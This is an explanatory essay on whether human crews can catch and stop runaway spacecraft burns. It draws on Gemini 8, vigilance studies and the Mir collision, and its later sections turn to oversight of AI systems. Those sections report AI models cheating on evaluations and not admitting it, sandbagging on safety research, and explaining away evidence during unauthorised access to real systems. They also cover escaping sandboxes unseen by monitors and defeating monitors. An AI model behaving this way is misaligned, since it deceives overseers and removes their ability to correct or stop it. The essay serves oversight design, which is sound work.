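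This is strong evidence that people aboard can stop a runaway thruster without help from the ground, but it also shows how long they may take. Excluding the quiet period, thruster 8 fired for about 13 minutes before Armstrong and Scott shut it off. Even in the gentlest of the three cases, the craft with 300 metres per second of delta-v reaches its point of no return after twelve and a half minutes. Armstrong and Scott had each spent about 125 hours in the mission simulator, and they reacted within 12 seconds. They spent nearly all the remaining time finding out what was wrong.

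A main engine firing in a straight line would probably be easier to identify than one small thruster among many. Even so, an overseer who can safely cut all propulsion should do that first, then look for the cause. The written limits on the overseer's card make this possible. The overseer should be able to find the cutoff by touch, without moving their head. It has to cut the power or propellant directly, because turning off the control system on Gemini 8 left the faulty thruster running.

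### What simulator tests add

One emergency with two highly trained astronauts cannot show how well people usually do. Researchers have tested pilots on a similar fault in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator in California, whose cab can move up to 60 feet (18 metres) vertically. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots each carry out the last part of a Moon landing 32 times. The pilot steered in half of the landings, and the automation steered in the rest. In some landings, a thruster stuck on or the radar readings became noisy 45 to 60 seconds after the start, and the pilot had to identify which failure had occurred.

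Five of the pilots met a failure in a quarter of their landings and the other five in three-quarters. The experimenters scored accuracy, not speed, with a measure called d′:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Here Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A pilot who diagnoses 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of good landings scores about 2.6, while one who reports a failure 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is one, scores zero. This measure suits the overseer's job because it accounts for false alarms, whereas the catch rate alone would give a perfect score to an overseer who stopped every burn.

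The pilots who faced frequent failures were significantly better at diagnosing them. It made no significant difference whether the pilot or the automation was steering, though with only ten pilots the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. However, an earlier study by Kessel and Wickens, which Marquez and Ramirez describe, found that people were slower to detect a change in a system's behavior when they were monitoring it, as overseers nearly always are, than when they were controlling it.

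These results probably overstate how well a crew would do on a real flight. Even the pilots in the low-failure group met a fault in one landing out of four, whereas an overseer may go a whole career without a runaway. The pilots also knew that only two faults were possible. And they could notice the simulated thruster failure from the motion of the cab and a jerk of the attitude indicator, while the crew of Gemini 8 felt nothing. Motion cues may therefore matter a good deal. *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, a thesis based on similar simulated landings, set out to compare pilots' detection with and without motion cues. In its first experiment, 14 experienced pilots had to spot a stuck thruster, a noisy flight director (the display that shows a pilot how to steer) or a fuel leak.

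Astronauts have some advantages over these volunteers. They train on their own craft for months or years and can rehearse a particular response until they hardly need to think about it. That training should help them decide and act faster. It helps less with understanding what has gone wrong, because nobody can rehearse a fault that the trainers have not imagined.

A driver taking over from an automated car may be an ordinary member of the public who was looking at a phone, while an overseer on watch is supposed to be looking at the craft. But the driver's task is simpler. The car usually sounds an alert, the wheel and pedals are within reach, and steering or braking is normally the right response. An overseer may get no alert, and the right response depends on the phase of flight. Tests of drivers taking over are therefore a better guide to how fast someone can return to a familiar control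 than to how fast an overseer can work out which control to use.

### Waking up and reaching the control

An overseer who is asleep takes longer to begin responding. Suppose an alarm takes 10 seconds to detect the motion, and the overseer then takes 15 seconds to wake, 15 to get out of a sleeping bag, 10 to cross the cabin, and 10 to read the display and operate the cutoff. These assumed times are optimistic, because people woken from deep sleep can be slow and confused for many minutes. Even so, they total 60 seconds, which is well within a limit of 750 seconds but too long for a limit of 50.

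The burn itself makes the journey harder. Everything floats in a coasting craft, but when an engine starts, anything loose falls towards the rear wall. If that wall is 5 metres away, a floating overseer would drift into it after 7 seconds at an acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second squared, the overseer would hit it in less than 2 seconds, about as hard as in a fall from 1.5 metres on Earth. At 20 metres per second squared, the impact would be like a fall from 10 metres, which could easily kill.

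With a second cutoff beside the sleeping place, the overseer wouldn't have to travel to the first. On the same assumptions, the overseer could then stop the engine after about 35 seconds, in time for the 50-second case. But the overseer would be acting half awake after only glancing at the display, so the crew should connect the second cutoff only while the craft is coasting and an unnecessary stop does no harm. They would also have to sleep strapped in.

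### Which runaways a person can stop

The Gemini 8 crew took 11.5 seconds to notice the motion and make a first move, which is a fair starting point for an overseer who is awake, trained and close to the controls. Adding a few seconds for the hardware gives a reasonable planning figure of about 15 seconds, provided that the first move is the right one and requires no diagnosis. A cautious team would double that figure because it comes from a single event.

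A person can therefore stop the gentlest runaway in open space, even starting from sleep. An awake overseer can also stop the burn at 3 metres per second squared, but the 50 seconds available are enough only if they cut the engine as soon as the burn crosses a written limit, without investigating first as Armstrong and Scott did. An overseer can also stop a slow spin if the controls still work and they act before the rotation becomes disabling. On Gemini 8, the rotation reached that point about three minutes after undocking.

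A gentle push 100 metres from a station is a marginal case. The craft would hit after 32 seconds, and the overseer has to cut the thrust within about 22 seconds to leave room for braking. An overseer who was already watching the distance might manage it, with 7 seconds to spare if the response takes the planned time and none if it takes twice as long. The 3-metre burn in open space is no better if the whole crew is asleep. In both situations a machine should stop the runaway by cutting the engine. The overseer can then check an independent source to see whether the burn was wrong, and decide whether to leave the engine off, brake or restart it. The overseer's role is still useful because the machine may have stopped a burn the crew needed.

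The remaining failures happen too fast for anyone to act. At 20 metres per second squared, the craft passes its point of no return in 7.5 seconds, less time than the Gemini 8 crew took to make their first move. A main engine firing 100 metres from a station also leaves too little time, as does almost any uncommanded thrust at 10 metres. Starliner's rocket can trigger an escape automatically because some failures are this fast. Nauka's thrusters fired for 15 to 20 minutes, which would have been ample time for someone with a working control to stop them, but only because the docking hooks held. If the hooks had let go, the module would have been only metres from the station, and nobody could have relied on reacting in time.

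People can help against these fast runaways only before they start. They can keep the inhibits in place whenever the craft does not need to fire, refuse consent to a burn they cannot verify, and keep the craft far enough away to give them time to act. Time to contact grows with the square root of distance, so moving a hold point from 10 metres to 250 makes it five times longer. At an acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, the time increases from 10 seconds to 50, which is enough for an alert overseer to use. At 3 metres per second squared, the overseer has only 13 seconds even from 250 metres, and the engine should have an inhibit on it.

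## Keeping overseers attentive, practised and willing to intervene

The 15 seconds allowed for an alert overseer to stop a burn are based on Gemini 8, whose astronauts had trained heavily and were on the first day of their flight. On a long mission, an overseer who has watched the software work perfectly for months may be looking elsewhere, may have forgotten how to fly the craft by hand, or may hesitate to intervene.

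### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long an airborne radar operator could usefully watch a screen. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test, which Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a 6-inch (15-centimetre) pointer move round a blank white dial, one step each second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Shalev says this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, though other accounts give 30 minutes. Some people watched for an hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

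After the first half hour, people watching for jumps missed many more of them, and they did not recover while they kept watching. A break restored their performance completely. In another version of the experiment, people also had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Having to wait for it made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. Warning people to expect more jumps at a certain time made no difference.

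Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in their field, but its cause is still in dispute. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review three explanations. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, become less willing to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop looking. Some early researchers thought that unwillingness mattered most when events came slowly, as they do on a coasting spacecraft. The remedy depends on the cause. A written limit helps an overseer who has become reluctant to report a doubtful reading, but not one who has stopped looking at the display.

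Rare signals are also easier to miss. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger. The larger disc appeared in 2 to 36 percent of the rows. The rarer it was, the less often people reported seeing it, both when it was there and when it wasn't. Runaway flight occurs in far fewer than 2 percent of burns.

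People with other work to do may also come to rely on a machine too much. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people noticed failures in an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people using the system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures, an effect the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently. Mackworth's participants also had nothing to do but watch, and they still missed signals, so relieving overseers of other work is only a partial solution. It will also be difficult on a flight to Mars, where a small crew will have plenty of other work.

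A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

A person who has only been watching also knows less about the situation when they have to take over. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then made the program fail. People who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide what to do next. Those who had kept more control over the decisions had lost less of their understanding.

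Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such problems follow from the way engineers automate. They give the machine the routine work and leave people to monitor it and handle whatever it can't, but people stay skilled and informed by doing the routine work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi restate the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), saying that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Overseers of a better autopilot therefore have to intervene less often, so they get less practice.

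### People supervising AI

Recent research suggests that people trust AI too readily in much the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check caught in two others, and contained an error that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not prove the code correct.

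Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence in their own check is therefore weak evidence that a burn is safe.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

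Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden errors and beginners 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents did not help programmers fix more errors. If the same is true in a cockpit, overseers will gain more from knowing how to fly than from long experience with the autopilot.

The experiment is better evidence about misplaced trust than about boredom. Each task lasted only minutes and the agent made mistakes in two-thirds of them, whereas an overseer aboard a spacecraft might wait years for a mistake.

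Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. This weakens the case for requiring an overseer's consent to every burn. After approving hundreds of good burns, the overseer may remove the inhibit for a wrong one out of habit. One way to reduce that risk is to make the overseer enter the burn's direction and length from an independent copy of the plan instead of pressing "yes". That takes longer, and people can also learn to copy numbers without thinking.

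### The collision with Mir

The clearest evidence from spaceflight on fatigue and fading skill comes from an accident under manual control. On June 25, 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was trying to dock an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control when the ship, which weighed about 7 tonnes, hit the station.

Progress ships normally docked automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. According to *Collision in Space*, an article from NASA's Ames Research Center, Kurs came from Ukraine and had become expensive after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russia wanted to rely on the manual backup, TORU, instead. With TORU, a cosmonaut aboard Mir steered the ship with hand controllers while watching video from a camera on the ship's nose. Cosmonauts had previously taken over within 200 metres of the station, and controllers now wanted to know whether TORU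 would work from several kilometres away.

Tsibliyev first tried this on March 4, taking control of another Progress at 8 kilometres, but no picture appeared on the screen. The crew looked for the ship through the windows, and Tsibliyev steered it past the station. The crew's guesses of the miss distance ranged from 30 to 200 metres. One suspected cause of the blank screen was interference from the Kurs radar, so controllers switched the radar off for the second attempt, which left Tsibliyev without any reading of the ship's distance or speed.

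He had last practised on a TORU simulator four months earlier, just before his launch, and Mir had none aboard. In those four months he had taken two days of rest. The crew had dealt with a fire, coolant leaks, tropical heat in parts of the station and power failures, and he had slept badly for the last two weeks. Lost sleep does less harm to a short, engaging task like this one than to long, dull ones such as keeping watch. Controllers had also told him to save the ship's fuel for a later inspection of Mir.

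When Tsibliyev took over at 6 kilometres, the ship was approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge its speed from how quickly the station grew on the screen. At 6.5 metres per second, the image takes nearly eight minutes to double in size from 6 kilometres away but only 38 seconds from 500 metres, so a pilot relying on it gets little warning until the ship is close. The ship was also coming from above, and he recalled in NASA's *Progress Collision* that the station looked very similar to the clouds below it.

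He realised that the ship was moving too fast when it was about 250 metres away, a minute before impact, and braked continuously. It hit at about 3 metres per second, damaging a solar array and puncturing the Spektr module. If the braking was steady, the ship needed about 370 metres to stop, so braking about 20 seconds earlier would have been enough to avoid the collision. This estimate is rough because it is calculated from the rounded figures above.

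The crew had about 28 minutes before falling air pressure would have forced them to leave, and they sealed off Spektr after about 11 minutes. They knew which hatch to close only because the flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, happened to see the impact through a window.

Energia, the company that ran Mir, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. Ryumin, a senior Energia official, told NASA in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (1997) that Tsibliyev had braked late and failed to cancel the ship's sideways motion. He also admitted that managers had relied too heavily on Tsibliyev's good simulator results and had agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Tsibliyev therefore had no one else assigned to call out errors. A Russian inquiry nevertheless blamed both him and the flight engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beleaguered Mir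 Crewmen May Be Fined in Accident* (1997). The Daily Universe quotes Tsibliyev as saying that Russia had a long tradition of looking for scapegoats.

Oberg (1998), in *Shuttle-Mir's Lessons for the International Space Station*, partly supports Tsibliyev's side. When trainers later matched their simulators to the real conditions, including the lighting, five of Russia's most experienced docking pilots all crashed. *Collision in Space* cautions that many of the simulations after the accident made the ship harder to control than it had been. Even so, a rested and practised pilot might have failed without range data, and nobody can say how much of the accident was due to fatigue or the four-month gap. The article also reports that in many simulations the ship would have missed the station if Tsibliyev had made no avoidance manoeuvre.

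### Reluctance to intervene

An overseer can see a problem, know how to stop it and still carry on. Ryumin says the Progress was already moving too fast at 400 metres and that Tsibliyev decided to continue. *Collision in Space* adds that the pattern of thruster firings shows no attempt to break off the docking.

His reasons aren't known, but he had several incentives to continue. His first attempt had failed, and Russian crews earned bonuses for completing their planned work. They were also used to deferring to mission control, and the Ames article links this deference to their acceptance of long hours and lost sleep. After the accident, officials hinted that they would fine the two cosmonauts. A crew could therefore lose money either by abandoning a docking or by continuing one that went wrong.

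Overseers may also defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to overlook a problem because an automated aid gave no warning, or to do something wrong because the aid recommended it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A second overseer therefore helps less if both see the same recommendation.

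An overseer should stop a burn whenever the chance of a runaway is above C/(C + H), where C is the harm from a needless stop and H is the harm from a runaway that nobody stops. If losing the ship is 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. But if the prospect of blame and lost pay makes a false alarm feel 100 times worse to the overseer, the threshold rises to 1 in 11. Planners should do this calculation when they set the written limits.

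Astronauts say they want the power to intervene. For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) invited 123 people at NASA to take a survey: 73 from the astronaut office and 50 analogue astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven began the survey and 25 finished it. None of them wanted AI to make decisions entirely by itself, and nearly all wanted people to be able to override it at any time. Most said they "somewhat" trusted AI in high-stakes settings. All wanted to help develop and train the AI they would fly with.

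The survey is a weak guide to how a real crew would behave. Only about eight respondents had been to space, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. The survey also asked about preferences in imagined emergencies, such as a punctured hull. Someone who wants an override may still not use it when the display looks normal and mission control wants the burn to go ahead.

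Agencies can remove some of the pressure on overseers to carry on with a task. They can promise not to punish an overseer for a false alarm, stop tying pay to completed tasks, and let a tired crew postpone a docking. Postponing takes time and sometimes uses propellant. A crew may also doubt that the agency will keep its promise after an expensive false alarm.

### Remedies and what they cost

Short watches have the best evidence. Half an hour's rest was enough to restore performance in Mackworth's test, and Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Long breaks are hard for a small crew to cover, because alternating half-hour watches takes two people to keep one on watch, with a handover every 30 minutes. Even Orion's 40 minutes out of contact behind the Moon would need a handover in the middle. The 30-second breaks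 take less crew time, but they leave the craft unwatched for about a tenth of the time unless someone else takes over. Noyes notes that feedback on performance also helped Mackworth's participants, as did amphetamines in the short term. However, a drug that keeps people awake is a poor choice for a crew already short of sleep.

Surprise drills expose overseers to faults more often, which should make them readier to report one. In the simulated Moon landings, pilots who often met failures were better at diagnosing them. The programming experiment also offers some support. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and their confidence was no better a guide than before. Drills would probably have to be frequent, because alertness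 in the same experiment faded after a single correct task. But frequent drills take up crew time, and an overseer may mistake a real runaway for another exercise. The crew should run drills in a simulator or with the engine inhibited, so that nobody cuts off a burn the craft needs.

Regular manual flying maintains the skill needed to take over, but practice alone does not eliminate complacency. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses adaptive automation, which moves control back and forth between person and machine. Researchers proposed it to keep the benefits of automation while limiting the loss of skill and awareness.

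Practice burns use propellant. A crew that changes the craft's speed by 1 metre per second and back again once a week uses 52 metres per second of delta-v in six months. That is about 4 percent of the reserve on a craft with 1.2 kilometres per second, and 17 percent on one with 300 metres per second. Practising only turns uses much less. A simulator aboard uses no propellant, but as the Mir pilots found, it has to reproduce the conditions that make the real task hard. Manual practice near a station is also a hazard, as when the Progress hit Mir during a test of manual control.

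Giving overseers real work can help or harm, depending on the work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people became complacent when they had other tasks, and Mackworth's participants did worse when they also had to listen for a telephone. Repairing a pump while keeping watch is therefore a bad combination. Work that is part of the watch, such as plotting the craft's position independently or predicting the software's next step, is more promising. Endsley and Kiris's results support this, because the people who kept more control over decisions also understood the situation better. But such work makes each watch more tiring, and a hard calculation can distract an overseer from the craft at the wrong moment.

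A machine could also watch the overseer and sound an alarm when their attention fades. Researchers have demonstrated such systems for tired drivers, but *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (2026) found them largely absent from air traffic control. Attention is hard to measure from outside. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish people who fixed a hidden error from those who missed it, and eye movements were not a reliable sign either. Those who fixed the error spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. An alarm that treated pauses in typing as inattention would have gone off more often for the people who fixed the error.

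## When the system understands more than the people watching it

Overseers who are rested, practised and willing to stop a burn, and who have hours to do it, can still fail if the flight system plans better than they do. They can normally check a burn against a plan that a person approved. If the system makes its own plans, there may be no such plan, and the overseers have to judge for themselves whether the burn is a good idea.

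Human overseers may be unable to tell a clever manoeuvre from a wrong one. All their information may come from the system they are judging. The system may behave differently when they are watching, or persuade them not to stop it. They may also be afraid to switch off a system that runs their life support. The experiments and incidents below involve AI models on Earth, not aboard spacecraft, and most of these are language models that write code and operate computers.

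### A good burn that looks like a fatal one

Suppose a spacecraft orbiting Earth at the Moon's distance has to leave for Mars, and must still be moving at 3 kilometres per second once it is clear of Earth's gravity. The obvious method is to speed up at once, which takes about 2.3 kilometres per second of delta-v, ignoring the Moon's gravity.

Slowing down first takes much less fuel. A braking burn of 830 metres per second makes the craft fall towards Earth, and five days later it passes 300 kilometres above the surface at nearly 11 kilometres per second. A second burn there, of 500 metres per second, sends it towards its destination. The same burn adds more energy to a craft that is already moving fast, so this route needs only about 1.3 kilometres per second in total.

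An overseer who had never met this manoeuvre would see the craft dive towards Earth. The correct burn also looks almost the same as a deadly one, because another 3 metres per second of braking, less than half a percent of the burn, would lower the craft's closest point to Earth by about 200 kilometres and take it into the atmosphere.

Engineers have known about this manoeuvre for decades, and overseers could learn it. A more capable system might find routes that are in no textbook, but overseers could still check a route they couldn't have found themselves. If they know the craft's true position and speed after the braking burn, they can use an ordinary laptop to calculate how close it will come to Earth.

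The burn's purpose is harder to check than its safety, because the purpose depends on what the system does next. The braking burn makes sense only if the second burn follows. On some routes, safety can be hard to check too. On a path past several moons, each flyby magnifies the error left by the one before, so the overseers' simpler program may predict a collision when the ship's own calculation correctly shows none.

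### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 burn in 1,000 is wrong, and that overseers flag 90 percent of the wrong burns and 2 percent of the good ones. In 100,000 burns, they would flag 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of their 2,088 alarms, or about 1 in 23, would be real.

In general, if p is the share of burns that are wrong, h the share of wrong burns that overseers flag and f the share of good burns that they flag, the share of alarms that are real is

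ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

Catching every wrong burn would raise the share of real alarms only to about 5 percent, because nearly all the alarms come from good burns. For half of the alarms to be real, the overseers would have to flag fewer than 1 good burn in 1,000. The share falls as the system becomes more reliable. If only 1 burn in 10,000 is wrong, about 1 alarm in 220 is real.

At each alarm, the crew would stop the burn, investigate, and nearly always find that the system was right and they had misunderstood it. After ten alarms, there is a 64 percent chance that all ten were false. The crew would learn to defer to the system, and they would be right about 22 times out of 23. But if they came to ignore half of their own alarms, they would stop only 45 percent of the wrong burns. This can happen without complacency, because the crew are still watching and still notice when something is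 odd.

Whether the crew should act on such a weak alarm depends on how much harm a needless stop does. Under the rule for when to stop a burn, a 4 percent chance of a runaway justifies stopping if the runaway would be more than about 22 times as bad as a needless stop. Cancelling the burn at each alarm and waiting two days for another chance would lose the crew about 42 days over 1,000 burns, and mission control would soon press them to raise fewer alarms. Pausing for an hour at each alarm instead would lose them 21 hours.

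A pause also leaves time for a second check. The table assumes that another overseer, working from different data, has the same success rates as the first.

| Per 100,000 burns | Wrong burns | Good burns | Share of flagged burns that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first | 90 | 1,998 | 4 percent |
| Flagged again after a pause | 81 | 40 | 67 percent |

If the crew cancel a burn only after the second flag, two out of three cancellations are justified, so the crew have much less reason to distrust their own alarms. But 19 of the 100 wrong burns then go ahead instead of 10. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the two overseers make unrelated mistakes. A manoeuvre that baffles one of them will probably baffle a colleague with the same training. And a pause does little harm only when the burn can wait, which the braking burn above the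 Moon can't.

### When the facts come from the system

A faulty computer can show a wrong number by accident. A more capable system could also summarise hundreds of sensors in a few lines, choose what to leave out and explain its own decisions. An overseer who suspected the system and asked why the engine was about to fire would get the answer from that same system.

Tests of AI models suggest that such answers are a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When testers asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but their answers would still mislead an overseer.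 More encouragingly, stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to training.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can also check that text for signs of trouble. Until recently, models had little control over how they wrote this reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI study in which researchers asked 13 models to change how they wrote it. The models succeeded in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of cases.

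That protection is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are eroding. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the earlier models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling what they wrote when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told.

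In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. In December, the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found some of the properties it examined weakening "faster than we anticipated". A crew bound for Mars in a few years should therefore not count on being able to read the reasoning of the ship's AI, even if engineers can read it when they design the craft.

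Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that logs and displays help against an uncooperative system only if the system can't alter them, and that engineers should protect them as carefully as any other security equipment. On a spacecraft, this would mean wiring a recorder directly to the valves and sensors and giving the flight system no way to write to it. Rein adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

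### Good behaviour during the watch

A system that could predict when its overseers were looking might behave well only at those times. Training may produce this pattern even in a system that is not hostile, if engineers reward good behaviour only when they can see it.

Current models often show signs of recognising a test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a flight system did the same, a year of faultless drills would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real emergency.

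The effect doesn't always make test results look too good. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. To the researchers' surprise, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Drills are therefore still worth running, but a crew shouldn't treat the results as a measurement of how the system will behave in real use.

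It can also be hard to tell whether a system did poor work or the task was hard. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model completed about 10 percent of the hidden scoring items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, against 16 percent when they presented matching tasks as capabilities work. In the working sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning mostly showed no decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and suggested that it treated the tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. A crew that asked the ship's system to help plan the system's shutdown would have trouble noticing a shortfall of that size.

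### A system that explains the evidence away

Persuasion is easiest when the system's own reasoning is slanted. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

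In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the rest of the task, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement at only about 1 percent of its steps. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but not while it was busy with the task.

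Questioning the model did little good. Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident from various points and asked whether its actions might be doing real harm. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was carrying on. It then withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm in a note it was told was private (27 percent against 13).

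Clear and recent instructions worked better. A reminder of which systems the task covered made the model stop immediately in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. A limit that engineers give such a system before launch might therefore have much less effect by the time of a burn months later. An overseer could repeat the limit just before each burn, but an inhibit would be safer because it does not depend on the system following the limit.

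Confusion between simulation and reality is particularly relevant to spaceflight because engineers train learned flight-control systems in simulators and crews run drills during the flight. A system that has been through thousands of simulated emergencies might treat a real one as another exercise.

Anthropic's assessment found no attempt to hide evidence and no aim beyond the assigned task. Another of the models stopped its attack when it identified its surroundings as real. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and Anthropic could not find a single cause for the slanted reasoning.

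### Can a weaker judge keep up?

The slanted reasoning also misled a new kind of monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed, though it caught the other incidents. Monitors that could block the model's actions as it worked caught this sort of behaviour reliably. This is a reason for an overseer to judge a burn by where the craft is going before listening to the system's explanation.

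A monitor that sees only actions can miss things too. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed-off environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

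An overseer with a window, a stopwatch and a separate accelerometer is in a similar position to that monitor, since they can see what the craft does but not why. The overseer has one advantage, because an engine can't fire without changing the craft's speed, while a program can do a great deal inside a computer without leaving an obvious trace. A large burn is therefore very hard to hide, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

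However, AISI says that developers typically use one leading AI model to monitor another. That monitor may be roughly as capable as the system it watches, and can read its output as fast as it appears. A crew watching a system that plans better than they do would be a weaker judge than the judges in the tests, so the results probably overstate the crew's chances of catching anything subtler than an engine burn.

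A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes. This conclusion assumes that models have to write down their plans, but AISI has found that they increasingly don't need to.

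A developer's case for safety can also depend on limits to what its models can do. Anthropic's first claim in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR in October. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

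A crew could not take much comfort from a flight system's limited abilities. If the system is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious trouble, each improvement in its planning makes it less safe, and those improvements are why a company would install it.

### A crew that depends on the system

Overseers who are sure that something is wrong may still be unable to act if the system they are watching also runs their air and power. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If the system stopped removing it, four people in a sealed cabin with 20 cubic metres of air would raise the level to 3 percent, enough to cause headaches and heavy breathing, in less than seven hours. With ten times as much air, it would take under three days.

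The danger of shutting down the system affects whether the crew should do it. Suppose that a full shutdown has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that an unchecked runaway would certainly do so. Under the rule for stopping, the crew should then shut the system down only if the chance of a runaway is above about 1 in 21. The alarms in the earlier example are real 1 time in 23, so the crew should leave the system running, even though they have good reason to worry. If they can cut the engine alone, with a 1 in 1,000 risk to their lives, the same alarm is more than enough reason to do it. Separate stop controls therefore matter even more when the system is hard to understand.

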